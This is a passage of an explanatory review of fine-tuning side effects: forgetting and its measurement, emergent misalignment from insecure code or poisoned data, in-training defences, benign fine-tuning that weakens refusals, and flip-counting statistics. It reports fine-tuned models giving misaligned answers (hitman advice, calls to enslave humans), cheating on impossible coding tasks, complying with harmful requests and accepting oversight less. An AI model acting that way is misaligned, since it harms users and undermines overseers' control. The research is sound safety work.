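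The self-distilled model got better at tool use and worse at science, and its divergence from its base on mathematics prompts is a single number that can't predict both changes. Wang and colleagues compared the subject matter of the tests with that of the training data and found the largest losses at intermediate distances. Scores mostly improved on tests that were very similar to the training data or very different from it. Wang and colleagues suggest that tasks in between are close enough for training to affect them but not close enough to benefit.

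The losses grew when the model was trained on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in sequence. With self-distillation, its mathematics score was 56.4% after the first stage but 34.4% at the end, and its tool-use score fell from 48.9% before any training to 9.9%. A version with a rapidly changing teacher copy fell to near zero after the third stage. The model trained with GRPO ended with higher scores than the original model in every category.

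The extra forgetting fits the prediction of the paper's theorem on excess divergence, but some of it was avoidable. Refreshing the teacher every ten steps and holding it fixed in between raised the AIME score to 57.5% and brought GPQA back up to 60.9%.

They also reversed much of the loss without more training. They kept only the 16 strongest directions of change in each weight matrix and applied them at half strength. The resulting model scored 50.2% on AIME, 61.6% on GPQA and 79.4% on the logic puzzles. It kept about three-quarters of the AIME gain and recovered more than two-thirds of each loss.

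### Equal scores before further training

A model may seem to have lost no abilities and still be prone to losing them in further training. Sheikh's drilled and once-trained models were equally accurate with the reasoning block open, although the drilled model had diverged much further from the base. Sheikh then trained each model a little more on material that did not teach mathematics. One stage used 8,544 everyday instructions once each. Two stress tests used only 20 updates but a learning rate three times as high. One used everyday instructions, and the other used puzzles whose example responses gave answers without reasoning.

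| Model | Forward KL before (nats per token) | Score before | After everyday instructions | After instruction stress test | After bare-answer stress test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 94.7% | 94.5% | 95.6% | 91.7% |
| Drilled | 0.111 | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| Once-trained | About 0 | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Fresh-solution | About 0 | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |
| Sharpened | About 0.08 | 93.1% | – | 95.0% | 92.4% |

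The fresh-solution model was trained on the same 579 problems as the drilled model, and just as often, but with a new solution each time. It stayed robust, so the drilled model's weakness came from repeating the same texts, not from having few problems. The sharpened model, trained on solutions that favoured the base model's most likely choices, was also robust, even though its outputs had moved three-quarters as far from the base model's as the drilled model's had.

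Divergence therefore identified the drilled model when accuracy could not, but it also flagged the sharpened model, which did not have the same weakness. Weight change separated the two better. Among 18 models, those trained on each solution about eight times had weight changes of 2.0% to 2.8% and lost 12 to 62 points in the instruction stress test. The others had weight changes of at most 1.2% and lost at most 1.7 points. On the digit task, by contrast, KL predicted forgetting much better than weight change did. Sheikh noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, and it may reflect how often each model repeated its texts. But Sheikh then predicted that a model drilled for five passes would fall in the gap between the groups, and it did, with a weight change of 1.35% and a loss of 9.5 points.

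The LoRA adapter may be part of the explanation. An adapter adds the product of two small matrices, *UV*, to the original weights, so a later update changes the weights by about *U*Δ*V* + Δ*U* *V*. The larger *U* and *V* are, the further each update moves the weights. Drilling had made *U* about twice as large, and later updates moved the drilled model's weights about 1.6 times as far as the once-trained model's.

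When Sheikh instead merged the drilled adapter into the base weights and started a new one, training on everyday instructions didn't harm the model. It still lost 9.4 points more than the once-trained model in the instruction stress test, so the adapter can't fully explain the losses. Replacing 6.25% of the later training data with the original solutions also raised the drilled model's score after that test from 59.3% to 91.5%.

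Sheikh found an effect in the same direction with a stronger model's solutions, a larger model, another model family and an arithmetic game. The size of the effect varied much more, from 12.6 to 61.1 extra points lost in repeats of the instruction stress test. The base model could already solve nearly all these problems, so the main results are about a skill it already had. When Sheikh taught the model something new, multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7, repetition mainly made it learn less. The drilled model reached 37.9% and the once-trained model 66.3%. The instruction stress test then eliminated the skill in both.

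### Suppressed and erased abilities

A drop in score can mean that a model has lost an ability, or that it still has the ability but no longer uses it. Researchers call an ability erased if the model would have to relearn it, and suppressed if a small change can bring it back.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, make a similar distinction in a simple mathematical model. A network has an old behaviour, which it uses with probability β, and a new one, which it uses the rest of the time. If the two never produce the same response, training on new examples alone minimises

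$$\log\frac{1}{1-\beta}+\mathrm{KL}(\text{new examples}\,\|\,\text{network's new behaviour}).$$

The first term is smallest when β is zero. Training therefore teaches the network to stop using the old behaviour, even if the network could still perform it perfectly. If a tenth of the training examples show the old behaviour, the best value of β is a tenth, which helps explain why replay works. Training that minimises reverse KL to a mixture of both behaviours also keeps the old one, but only because the target includes it. The model has no prompts, so it can't represent a network that uses each behaviour only for the requests it suits.

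Sheikh's experiments show that suppression can be hard to tell from erasure. After the stress tests, the drilled model often stopped reasoning after a few lines or got stuck in loops. Adding the word "Wait" whenever it stopped early recovered 41% of its extra loss after the instruction stress test and 6.5% after the bare-answer test. Preventing it from ending its turn before it closed the reasoning block recovered 43% after the instruction test and nothing after the bare-answer test. By the standard Sheikh had set in advance, these results counted as lost ability.

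Brief training overturned that conclusion by showing that the model had kept its mathematical ability but lost the habit of reasoning to the end. After the instruction stress test, five updates on worked solutions to new problems closed 98% of the gap with the once-trained model. The same training barely changed the once-trained model, so the updates were restoring lost performance and not just teaching mathematics. Sheikh then tried 20 updates on ordinary chat prompts with reasoned responses that contained almost no mathematics. These closed 98% of the gap after the instruction stress test and 97% after the bare-answer test.

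Qwen3-8B's scores may also have fallen partly because its abilities were suppressed rather than lost. Fine-tuning it on news articles, which are unrelated to the puzzles in BIG-Bench Hard, raised its score on that benchmark from 47.4% to 53.9%, about 70% of the way back to its pretrained ancestor's score. On MMLU-Pro, the same training lowered its score further, from 34.7% to 26.9%, while fine-tuning on the biomedical documents raised it to 37.5%.

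Refusals can hide knowledge too. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested models on cultural questions covering 16 countries. Instruction-trained models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the harmless ones. They refused some questions even though their internal probabilities matched human survey answers. On others, they answered freely but got the survey pattern wrong, so reducing refusals would not fix those errors.

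Repeated sampling is a less demanding way to look for hidden knowledge. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, taught a Llama model the code numbers of medical terms. They counted a fact as latent if the model produced the right code in at least one of 50 samples before training. The model learned these facts in an average of 2.9 passes through the data, compared with 11.4 for the rest, so fast learning can be a sign that the model already had some knowledge of a fact. Not finding the right code is much weaker evidence about what the model knows than finding it, because 50 samples can easily miss an answer that the model rarely gives.

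KL divergence doesn't show whether fine-tuning suppressed an ability or erased it. It depends only on the probabilities of the models' responses, so two fine-tuned models that respond identically have the same divergence, even if restoring an ability would take five updates in one and thousands in the other. To tell suppression from erasure, a team has to try to restore the ability with training that doesn't reteach it, and compare the result with a model that never lost it.

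How much the distinction matters depends on what the team plans to do with the model. For people who use the model as released, a suppressed ability is still a loss, and a model that solves 22.5% of problems instead of 95% is badly damaged. For a developer who can train it further, the same drop may take little training to repair and may be a poor reason to discard a real gain on another task. If the aim was to remove dangerous knowledge, suppression is not enough. Sheikh cites earlier work in which knowledge that a model seemed to have unlearned came back after brief fine-tuning on loosely related text.

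## Narrow training with broad harmful effects

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed or harmful examples can also make a model broadly harmful, even on subjects the examples never mentioned. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A model can learn exactly what the examples teach and still become dangerous to people who ask it about something else.

### Insecure code and its control datasets

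In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. The requests didn't mention security, and each response was code with a security flaw and no comment or warning. GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code before this training, but afterwards it did so in more than 80% of new tasks.

The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model judge the answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Misaligned answers from models like this one include advice to hire a hitman to kill an unwanted husband and the claim that AIs should enslave humans. The researchers chose questions likely to bring out such answers, so 20% is not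 an estimate for everyday use. The same training produced misaligned answers about 50% of the time in the newer GPT-4.1 and almost never in weaker models.

Three control datasets help to narrow down the cause:

- Secure code, to test whether any training on code has this effect.
- Examples of complying with harmful requests, to test whether a general weakening of safety training has it.
- The same insecure code, but with users who explicitly ask for it, for example for educational purposes.

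None of them produced similar misalignment. The educational version is the most informative because it kept the same responses and changed only the requests, so that the assistant was writing flawed code for a lesson rather than maliciously slipping it into a stranger's program. Betley and colleagues infer that the intent implied by the examples matters more than their content.

Training data without code can also produce the effect. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be evil, had it continue number sequences, and made a dataset of 14,927 examples that left out the instruction. The continuations often contained numbers such as 666 and 911. Models trained on this dataset also gave misaligned answers, mostly when the format of the question resembled the training data. Training on sequences that GPT-4o wrote without the evil instruction had little or no such effect.

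### Why the trained task could not reveal the harm

Suppose two fine-tuned models write identical code, but one also gives harmful advice about marriage and medicine. They would have the same score on coding tasks and the same divergence from the base model on coding prompts, so no measurement on coding prompts could distinguish them.

Divergence on unrelated prompts can be a sign that narrow training has had broad harmful effects. Suppose GPT-4o's true rate of misaligned answers to the selected questions was one in 1,000, low enough that a modest sample could easily contain none. If fine-tuning raised that rate to 20%, the reverse KL on those questions would be at least 0.88 nats per response. A team that expected a coding fine-tune to leave such answers unchanged would have good reason to read some of them.

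Harmless training also changes answers to unrelated questions, so the answers would still have to be read. Betley and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on either secure or insecure code and tested it every ten steps. At first, the probability of misaligned choices changed quickly in both versions. The two separated only after about 40 steps, when the probability rose steadily in the insecure version and levelled off or fell in the secure one. The insecure version was still getting better at its task while the misalignment grew, so stopping early would not have been a reliable remedy.

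The unrelated prompts also have to include ones that elicit the harmful behavior. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, who supervised the insecure-code study, described a model trained on recipes that were normal except that those with fish or seafood also included something poisonous. When asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but when asked how to do it in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. Few everyday prompts mention the sea, so an average over them would barely reflect the change.

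### Scoring each behaviour as a shift from the base

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark called EMERGE that measures eight kinds of harmful behaviour before and after fine-tuning. The base model here is the instruction-trained model that each fine-tune started from. If *r* is the share of responses that show a behaviour, its shift is

$$\Delta=\frac{r_{\text{tuned}}-r_{\text{base}}}{1-r_{\text{base}}}.$$

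A score of 0 means no change, 1 means that every scored response shows the behaviour after fine-tuning, and a negative score means that fine-tuning made the behaviour rarer. A rise from 0% to 50% and a rise from 60% to 80% both score 0.5, because each is half of the largest possible increase.

Unlike KL divergence, this measure distinguishes harm from improvement, but it scales them unequally. If a harmful behaviour starts at a rate of 10%, the worst possible shift is 1, while eliminating the behaviour gives a shift of only −0.11. A modest deterioration in one behaviour could therefore mask a valuable improvement in another when the shifts are averaged.

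EMERGE leaves out test items on the subject of the training data, so a model trained on bad medical advice is not tested on medicine. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. The table shows averages across the datasets.

| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception | Change in capability (points) | Change in coherent responses (points) |
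|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

For 12 of the datasets, the researchers also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. These models' shifts were close to zero, so the bad answers caused the harm, rather than fine-tuning on those subjects alone.

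Capability tests would have missed most of this. Llama-3.3-70B lost less than two points of capability, while its average shift was 0.306. Ministral lost more capability, and some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence, since a wrong answer can look like a dishonest one. Deception was already common before fine-tuning, at 46% to 70%, so a shift of 0.4 in deception is a rise of less than 40 percentage points.

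The result for Qwen3.8-27B may reflect the training method more than the model's resistance. Most of the model's layers process text with a mechanism that the LoRA adapters didn't modify, so the adapters may have had less influence on it.

Domingues and colleagues also asked all 104 fine-tuned models Betley and colleagues' original eight questions. The resulting rate predicted the average shift well (a rank correlation of 0.84) but was a poor predictor of which behaviours had changed. In 68% of the pairs of models with identical rates, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average rate of 0.00 across the eight models, even though discrimination had shifted by 0.18. Domingues and colleagues trained each model on each dataset only once, so small differences in these figures may not replicate.

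### What predicts the spread

Low training loss is a warning sign when the training examples are bad. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that, in most runs, answers to unrelated questions became more harmful as the loss fell.

The researchers also varied the learning-rate schedule, looking for one that would teach a model risky financial advice without the broader harm, and found none. On question sets with at least 200 items, no run with a lower loss was more than about four points safer, out of 100, than a run with a higher loss. When they trained models on chemistry questions from a public forum, even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though the most downvoted answers caused more.

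Some questions draw harmful answers much more often than others, and the model's activations before fine-tuning partly predict which. Zhang and colleagues recorded the activations each question produced before the narrow training, and these explained 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmful the later answers were. The later harmfulness scores also correlated at about 0.3 with those of the model's pretrained ancestor. That fits the idea that fine-tuning can push an assistant back towards its ancestor, but the two models' average scores usually differed, so a simple return can't be the whole explanation. These experiments covered only two closely related Qwen models.

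In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found a simpler predictor. They took 822 real user prompts that a model could answer harmfully and measured each one's distance from the average training prompt in the base model's activations. After fine-tuning, the prompts closest to the training data drew the most harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The −0.73 is based on averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at whichever layer worked best, so predictions for a single prompt would be much less accurate.

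Li and colleagues use this result to argue against a popular explanation, which Evans favours, that narrow training changes the character the model plays. A thoroughly evil character should be evil on every subject. When they instead told a model to play such a character, the harm did not fade with distance from the training data. I don't expect this to settle the matter, since training might bring out a character only partially, and more strongly in familiar settings.

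The format of the training data also matters. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, the rate of misaligned answers changed substantially, and the code versions were on average about half as harmful. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) likewise finds that emergent misalignment depends heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. A team checking a new fine-tune should therefore start with prompts that resemble the training data in form, even if their subject is unrelated.

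### Five defences during training

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested five ways to let a model learn a narrow task without the broader harm:

- A KL penalty for moving away from the original, safe model.
- A similar penalty on the distance between the two models' activations.
- Persona vectors, which push the activations towards "evil" during training so that the weights don't have to move that way.
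- Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that it is a malicious assistant.
- Interleaving, which mixes ordinary, harmless examples into the training data.

They also developed a version of interleaving that selects its examples. It scores each candidate example by how much less likely the answer is under deliberately misaligned models than under the safe model, relative to the safe model's loss. It keeps the highest-scoring examples but discards refusals, because they had made the trained models less coherent. The method uses divergence between models to find the texts on which misalignment makes the most difference.

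The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The first three columns are averages over four harmful datasets, covering code, law, medicine and security. The last column comes from separate training on a harmless task, algebra in which symbols such as + and × have swapped meanings.

| Defence | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Harmful answers on the trained task | Incoherent answers to unrelated questions | Score on hardest swapped algebra |
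|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% | 37.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Activation penalty | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% | 37.7% |
| Persona vectors | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% | 39.2% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% | 38.4% |
| Random interleaving | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% | 38.2% |
| Selected interleaving | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% | 38.5% |

The KL penalty prevented more than 90% of the broad misalignment, but it also halved what the model learned from the narrow data and stopped it from learning the swapped algebra at all. Kaczér and colleagues computed the penalty on the training examples, so it discouraged change on the same prompts where a developer wants change, whether the new behaviour was harmful or useful.

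The model can still learn some unfamiliar tasks under the penalty. On questions in Faroese, which the original model always got wrong, the fine-tuned model scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. The algebra may be harder to learn under a penalty because it contradicts what the model already knows well, while the Faroese task mostly adds to what it knows.

Selected interleaving, which added harmless examples equal to only 5% of the original data, did best overall. Persona vectors left slightly less misalignment, but they interfered with reinforcement learning. Ordinary training raised a smaller model's score on school mathematics from 66.3% to 90.7%, while training with persona vectors left it at 66.0% or lower.

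The models in the first and last rows gave harmful answers on the trained task at almost the same rate, but one was misaligned on unrelated questions about 20 times as often as the other.

These low rates may still overstate the protection. Most of the results come from single runs, and the general test used only eight questions, each in three formats. Evans told Qureshi that mixing in good data, later corrective training and prompts that excuse the bad behaviour can each leave a model that looks aligned in ordinary tests but misbehaves when a prompt resembles the original training. Kaczér and colleagues also cite earlier work in which misalignment returned after a little more training without the KL penalty.

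### Harmless data that weakens refusals

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models using ordinary data, such as general instructions, programming exercises and medical exam questions. In 84 of them, the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

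Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses to explain how to rob a bank. It began to list the steps after training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a common set of general instructions, but still refused when it instead received the same amount of training on school mathematics problems. General instructions weakened refusals far more often than exam-style tasks did, though repeating the same training with a different random seed could change the compliance rate by up to 26 points.

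A fine-tuned model might comply with harmful requests because it no longer distinguishes them from harmless ones, or because it still distinguishes them and answers anyway. To find out which, Cao and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to separate the two kinds of request in each original model. They then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. The table shows the median separation as a share of the original model's.

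| Where the probe reads | Fine-tunes with weaker refusals | Other fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Last token before the answer starts | 0.38 | 0.87 |

Harmfulness was still as readable at the end of the request as it had been before fine-tuning, even in a model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But just before the answer, the representations of harmful requests had moved towards those of harmless ones. Fine-tunes that weakened refusals more left less separation at that point (a rank correlation of −0.87).

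The size of the change in activations would have been misleading. At the end of the request, activations had moved almost twice as far in the models with weaker refusals as in the others, yet the separation between harmful and harmless requests was intact. Most of the movement was in directions that didn't affect this separation.

This looks more like suppression than erasure, though the probe can't prove it. Finding information with a probe doesn't establish that the model uses it, and Cao and colleagues haven't tested whether this information can help restore refusals. The near-perfect readings also depended partly on the choice of requests. On requests from other sources, the models with weaker refusals kept a median of 84% of the separation at the end of the request and 46% just before the answer.

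Not every side effect was harmful. Gemma-3-12B complied with 7.3% of the harmful requests before fine-tuning, and one of its fine-tuned versions complied with only 1.7%, although nothing in the training data was meant to make it safer.

### Narrow training with broad benefits

If bad examples on one subject can make a model worse on others, good examples might make it better. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They replaced 5% of the data in a standard reinforcement-learning run with conversations about health, in which they rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness about uncertainty. A comparison model received the same amount of training on standard data only.

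The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and its average gain across all 19 was 11.3 points. Fourteen of the improvements were statistically significant, and so was one decline. On impossible coding tasks, where a model can appear to succeed only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. It gained only 3.7 points on a general test of misalignment, which could be due to chance.

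A further control shows that the reward mattered, not just the conversations. In a version of the experiment covering many subjects, Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded a model for general helpfulness and following instructions. That model showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on seven.

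Some of the improvement could have come from the model refusing more often. In the version with many subjects, refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. But when the researchers compared only cases where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. It also matched or beat the comparison model on science, mathematics, programming and following instructions, so the alignment gains came without a measurable loss of capability.

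The health experiment is only roughly the reverse of the insecure-code experiment. Its conversations were narrow in subject, but honesty and caution apply almost everywhere, so their spread may be less surprising than a model trained to write flawed code advising someone to hire a hitman.

In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) used narrower training data. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model trained to be helpful but not safe, which gave unsafe responses to more than 90% of the test requests. They trained versions of it on 500 ordinary examples and 500 safe responses to a single kind of harmful request, either harassment or illegal activity. Every version became much safer on other kinds of request, including kinds the researchers had removed from the training data. Even in the least successful version, the rate of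 harmful responses fell by about 56 percentage points.

A model that refused everything would also do well on that test, so the result might reflect a general habit of refusing. Del Pinal and colleagues have some evidence of a more specific change. They based the safe responses on different ethical theories, and most of the models later agreed with statements typical of the theory used in their training, which a habit of refusing wouldn't explain.

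Good training can also repair emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a small number of correct examples suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code, even when the examples came from a different subject. The speed of recovery is less certain. In *An Emergent Mirage*, misaligned models at first seemed to recover almost immediately, but differences in the length of the training responses largely explained the speed.

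Evans expects good behaviour to spread much as bad behaviour does, but thinks this will be less useful to developers than the spread of bad behaviour is harmful. Almost any kind of misalignment is bad, whereas developers want a particular kind of good behaviour and need it to be extremely reliable. For example, Del Pinal and colleagues' least successful model improved greatly but still gave harmful responses to about a third of the requests.

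Unintended changes can therefore be harmful or beneficial, and a large divergence on questions far from the training data is consistent with either.

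## Separating intended effects from incidental ones

A fine-tuned model usually differs from its base in many ways, and only some of the differences come from what the developer meant to teach. Others come from the format of the training data, further training itself, or chance. Researchers separate these by comparing the two models question by question, training control models that each leave out one possible cause, and tracing particular changes back to training examples or internal features.

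### Counting fixes and breakages

A positive flip is a test question that the base model got wrong and the fine-tuned model gets right. A negative flip is the reverse. Suppose that on a test of 1,000 questions, one fine-tuned model has 30 positive flips and 10 negative flips, while another has 150 positive and 130 negative. Both answer 20 more questions correctly than the base model, a gain of 2 percentage points.

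The gain is much better established for the fine-tune that changed less. If training had no overall effect on accuracy, each flipped question would be as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, like a coin toss. In 40 tosses, the gap between heads and tails has a standard deviation of √40, or 6.3, so a gap of 20 would be surprising. In 280 tosses, the standard deviation is 16.7, so a gap of 20 would be ordinary.

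McNemar's test makes this comparison. With *b* questions flipped one way and *c* the other, the version in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

| Fixed | Broken | Gap in standard deviations | McNemar's statistic | Chance of a gap this large with no real effect | 95% interval for the gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 3.2 | 10.0 | About 0.2% | 0.8 to 3.2 |
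| 150 | 130 | 1.2 | 1.4 | About 23% | −1.3 to 5.3 |

Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't enter the formula. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a slightly more cautious form that subtracts 1 from the gap before squaring it, which gives 9.0 and 1.3 here.

So for a fixed gain, the more answers change, the weaker the evidence of improvement and the greater the disruption for people who relied on the old answers. *MUSCLE* (2024), a study of language-model updates, found negative flip rates of up to more than 60%, and negative flips were more common where the overall gain was smaller. Some of the largest counts came from summarisation, where the score is continuous and even a slight drop can count as a flip.

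Published rates are not always comparable because their denominators differ. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides negative flips by all the test questions. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the questions the old model got right. If the base model in the example got 500 questions right, the 130 breakages are a rate of 13% by the first definition and 26% by the second.

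### Flips caused by luck

On a multiple-choice test, a model can guess right once and wrong the next time without having learned or forgotten anything. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) subtracts an estimate of these flips. If the earlier model has accuracy *a* on questions with *k* options, it is right by luck on (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1) of them. The estimate is this fraction multiplied by the share of questions that the later model gets wrong.

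If both models score 60% with four options, the correction is 0.133 × 0.4, or 5.3% of the questions. The correction assumes that the two models' guesses are independent, but both probably guess on the same hard questions. If the two models knew exactly the same answers, 10% of the questions would flip from right to wrong by luck, so the correction would remove only about half of the false forgetting.

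Even so, counting flips exposes losses that an average hides. Harmon and colleagues point out that remembering one American president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They compared almost 30 models with the models they were trained from, on 12 benchmarks. After pretrained models were trained to reason, they correctly answered many mathematics and logic questions that they had previously got wrong. They newly got few questions wrong overall, but a moderate share of those about general knowledge and a large share of those about culture.

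Repeated sampling deals with luck more directly. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked Qwen 2.5 and its successor Qwen 3 the same 2,000 exam questions ten times each. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points. By Cacioli's criterion, Qwen 3 did reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254, with no reliable change on the rest. It improved in economics, physics and psychology and got worse in law.

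The criterion was lenient because it required a difference of only two answers in ten. A question that both models answer correctly half the time would meet it by chance about half the time. But most of the changes were far larger, with a median shift of nine answers in ten among the questions that changed.

Cacioli also shuffled the version labels 1,000 times, and 95% of the shuffles produced no more than 299 changes in either direction. Tossing a coin for each of the 560 changed questions gives almost exactly the same limit, so the shuffle seems to have tested which way the changes went rather than whether they happened. If so, the 254 deteriorations could fall below the limit without being noise. McNemar's statistic for the same counts is 4.8, which is moderate evidence of a net gain.

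Luck can also make a model appear to have forgotten something when researchers compare it with its own best checkpoint. Shen and colleagues checked for this with cross-fitting, which uses some of the sampled responses to choose the best checkpoint and others to score it. They repeated the split 100 times and averaged the results.

### Divergence on the questions that broke

Divergence could still be useful if it showed which questions the model began to get wrong after an update. Sheng and Lu tested this on five updates within model families, using models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked whether adding KL or the change in a response's likelihood improved on predictions made from the new model's confidence alone.

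On multiple-choice questions, confidence was the best predictor. KL and likelihood added predictive value for three of the five updates on a hard mathematics test, and they helped most often on code. A single wrong line can make fluent code fail, which may be why confidence is a poorer guide there. The code results are also the least certain, because the smaller test had only 10 to 17 negative flips per update.

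Sheng and Lu ran the main test of these predictions only on questions that the old model had answered correctly, where a flip can only be for the worse. A team using the model wouldn't have the answer key, so a large change could equally be a repair. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model, choosing the predictor after seeing the results. Only one of the three cases they describe produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. The old model restores some lost answers but also undoes some of the new model's fixes.

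### Whether GPT-4 got worse in 2023

A public dispute in 2023 shows how much the choice of questions can distort a count of flips. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. In the original test, the model had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Its accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, as reported in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many users already believed that the model had declined, and the result seemed to confirm it.

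Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, and they tried 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered that a number was prime, and the June version almost always answered that it was composite. They concluded that neither version was really checking whether the numbers were prime, and that the model's default guess had changed.

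Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own. Their revised figures break down as follows.

| Numbers | March version correct | June version correct |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% |

There were at least 476 negative flips among the primes and at least 147 positive flips among the composites. A test using only composites would have shown an improvement of 29 points. McNemar's test would not have guarded against this misleading result, because both changes are far too large to be due to chance.

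The March version did better on these composites than Narayanan and Kapoor's result would suggest, probably because the numbers were easier. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so many were even or had another small factor. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes, both above 30.

Much of the remaining decline came from a change in how the model responded. When asked to think step by step, the March version wrote 638 characters on average, and the June version wrote about four, just enough for a yes or no. Without that instruction, accuracy fell from 59.6% in March to 51.0% in June, a drop of 9 points instead of 33. Similarly, the share of GPT-4's coding answers that ran directly and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%, but the newer version had started adding text around its code, which counted against it.

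Narayanan and Kapoor's reading fits these figures better than a loss of mathematical ability does. They still didn't dismiss the users' complaints, because software built on GPT-4 could stop working after such a change even if a new prompt would have recovered the old performance.

### Controls for a fine-tuning experiment

Counting flips can show that a model changed, but not which part of the training caused the change. To find the cause, researchers need further training runs that each differ from the original in one respect.

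| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Repeat the training with new random seeds | One run was unusually lucky or unlucky |
| Train for as long on neutral data | Any further training would have had this effect |
| Shuffle the labels or randomise the rewards | The model learned only the format, or which answer is most common |
| Remove the suspected examples | The rest of the data would have had the same effect |
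| Run both models on the same scenarios | One model faced harder scenarios |

**Repeated seeds.** A seed determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Testing one model on more questions can't replace training it again with a different seed. Domingues and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.213 to 0.225 for Gemma-3-12B's average shift towards harmful behaviour, but they trained each model only once on each dataset, so the interval reflects only the choice of test items. Cao and colleagues' compliance rates moved by up to 26 points when only the seed changed. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeats each initial fine-tune with five seeds. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 8 points, an average shift of 12 points over five runs has a standard error of 3.6 and is hard to attribute to luck. In a single run, a true effect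 of 12 points could easily appear as 4 or 20.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares an unmodified Qwen3.5-9B with two fine-tuned versions, one trained on data with no harmful examples and the other on only harmful examples.

| Behaviour | Unmodified | Harmless data | Harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned answers about its own interests | 95.6% | 96.6% | 84.5% |
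| Accepts human oversight | 91.4% | 88.5% | 85.8% |

The fall on questions about self-interest appears only with the harmful data, and is 12 points relative to the harmless version (95% interval 8 to 17). On oversight, about half of the 5.6-point fall also appears in the harmless version, so a team without this control would have attributed too much of the fall to the harmful examples. The study treats its oversight results as only suggestive. The harmless version also refused fewer harmful requests, 79% against 87%, but the test was small enough that this difference could be noise.

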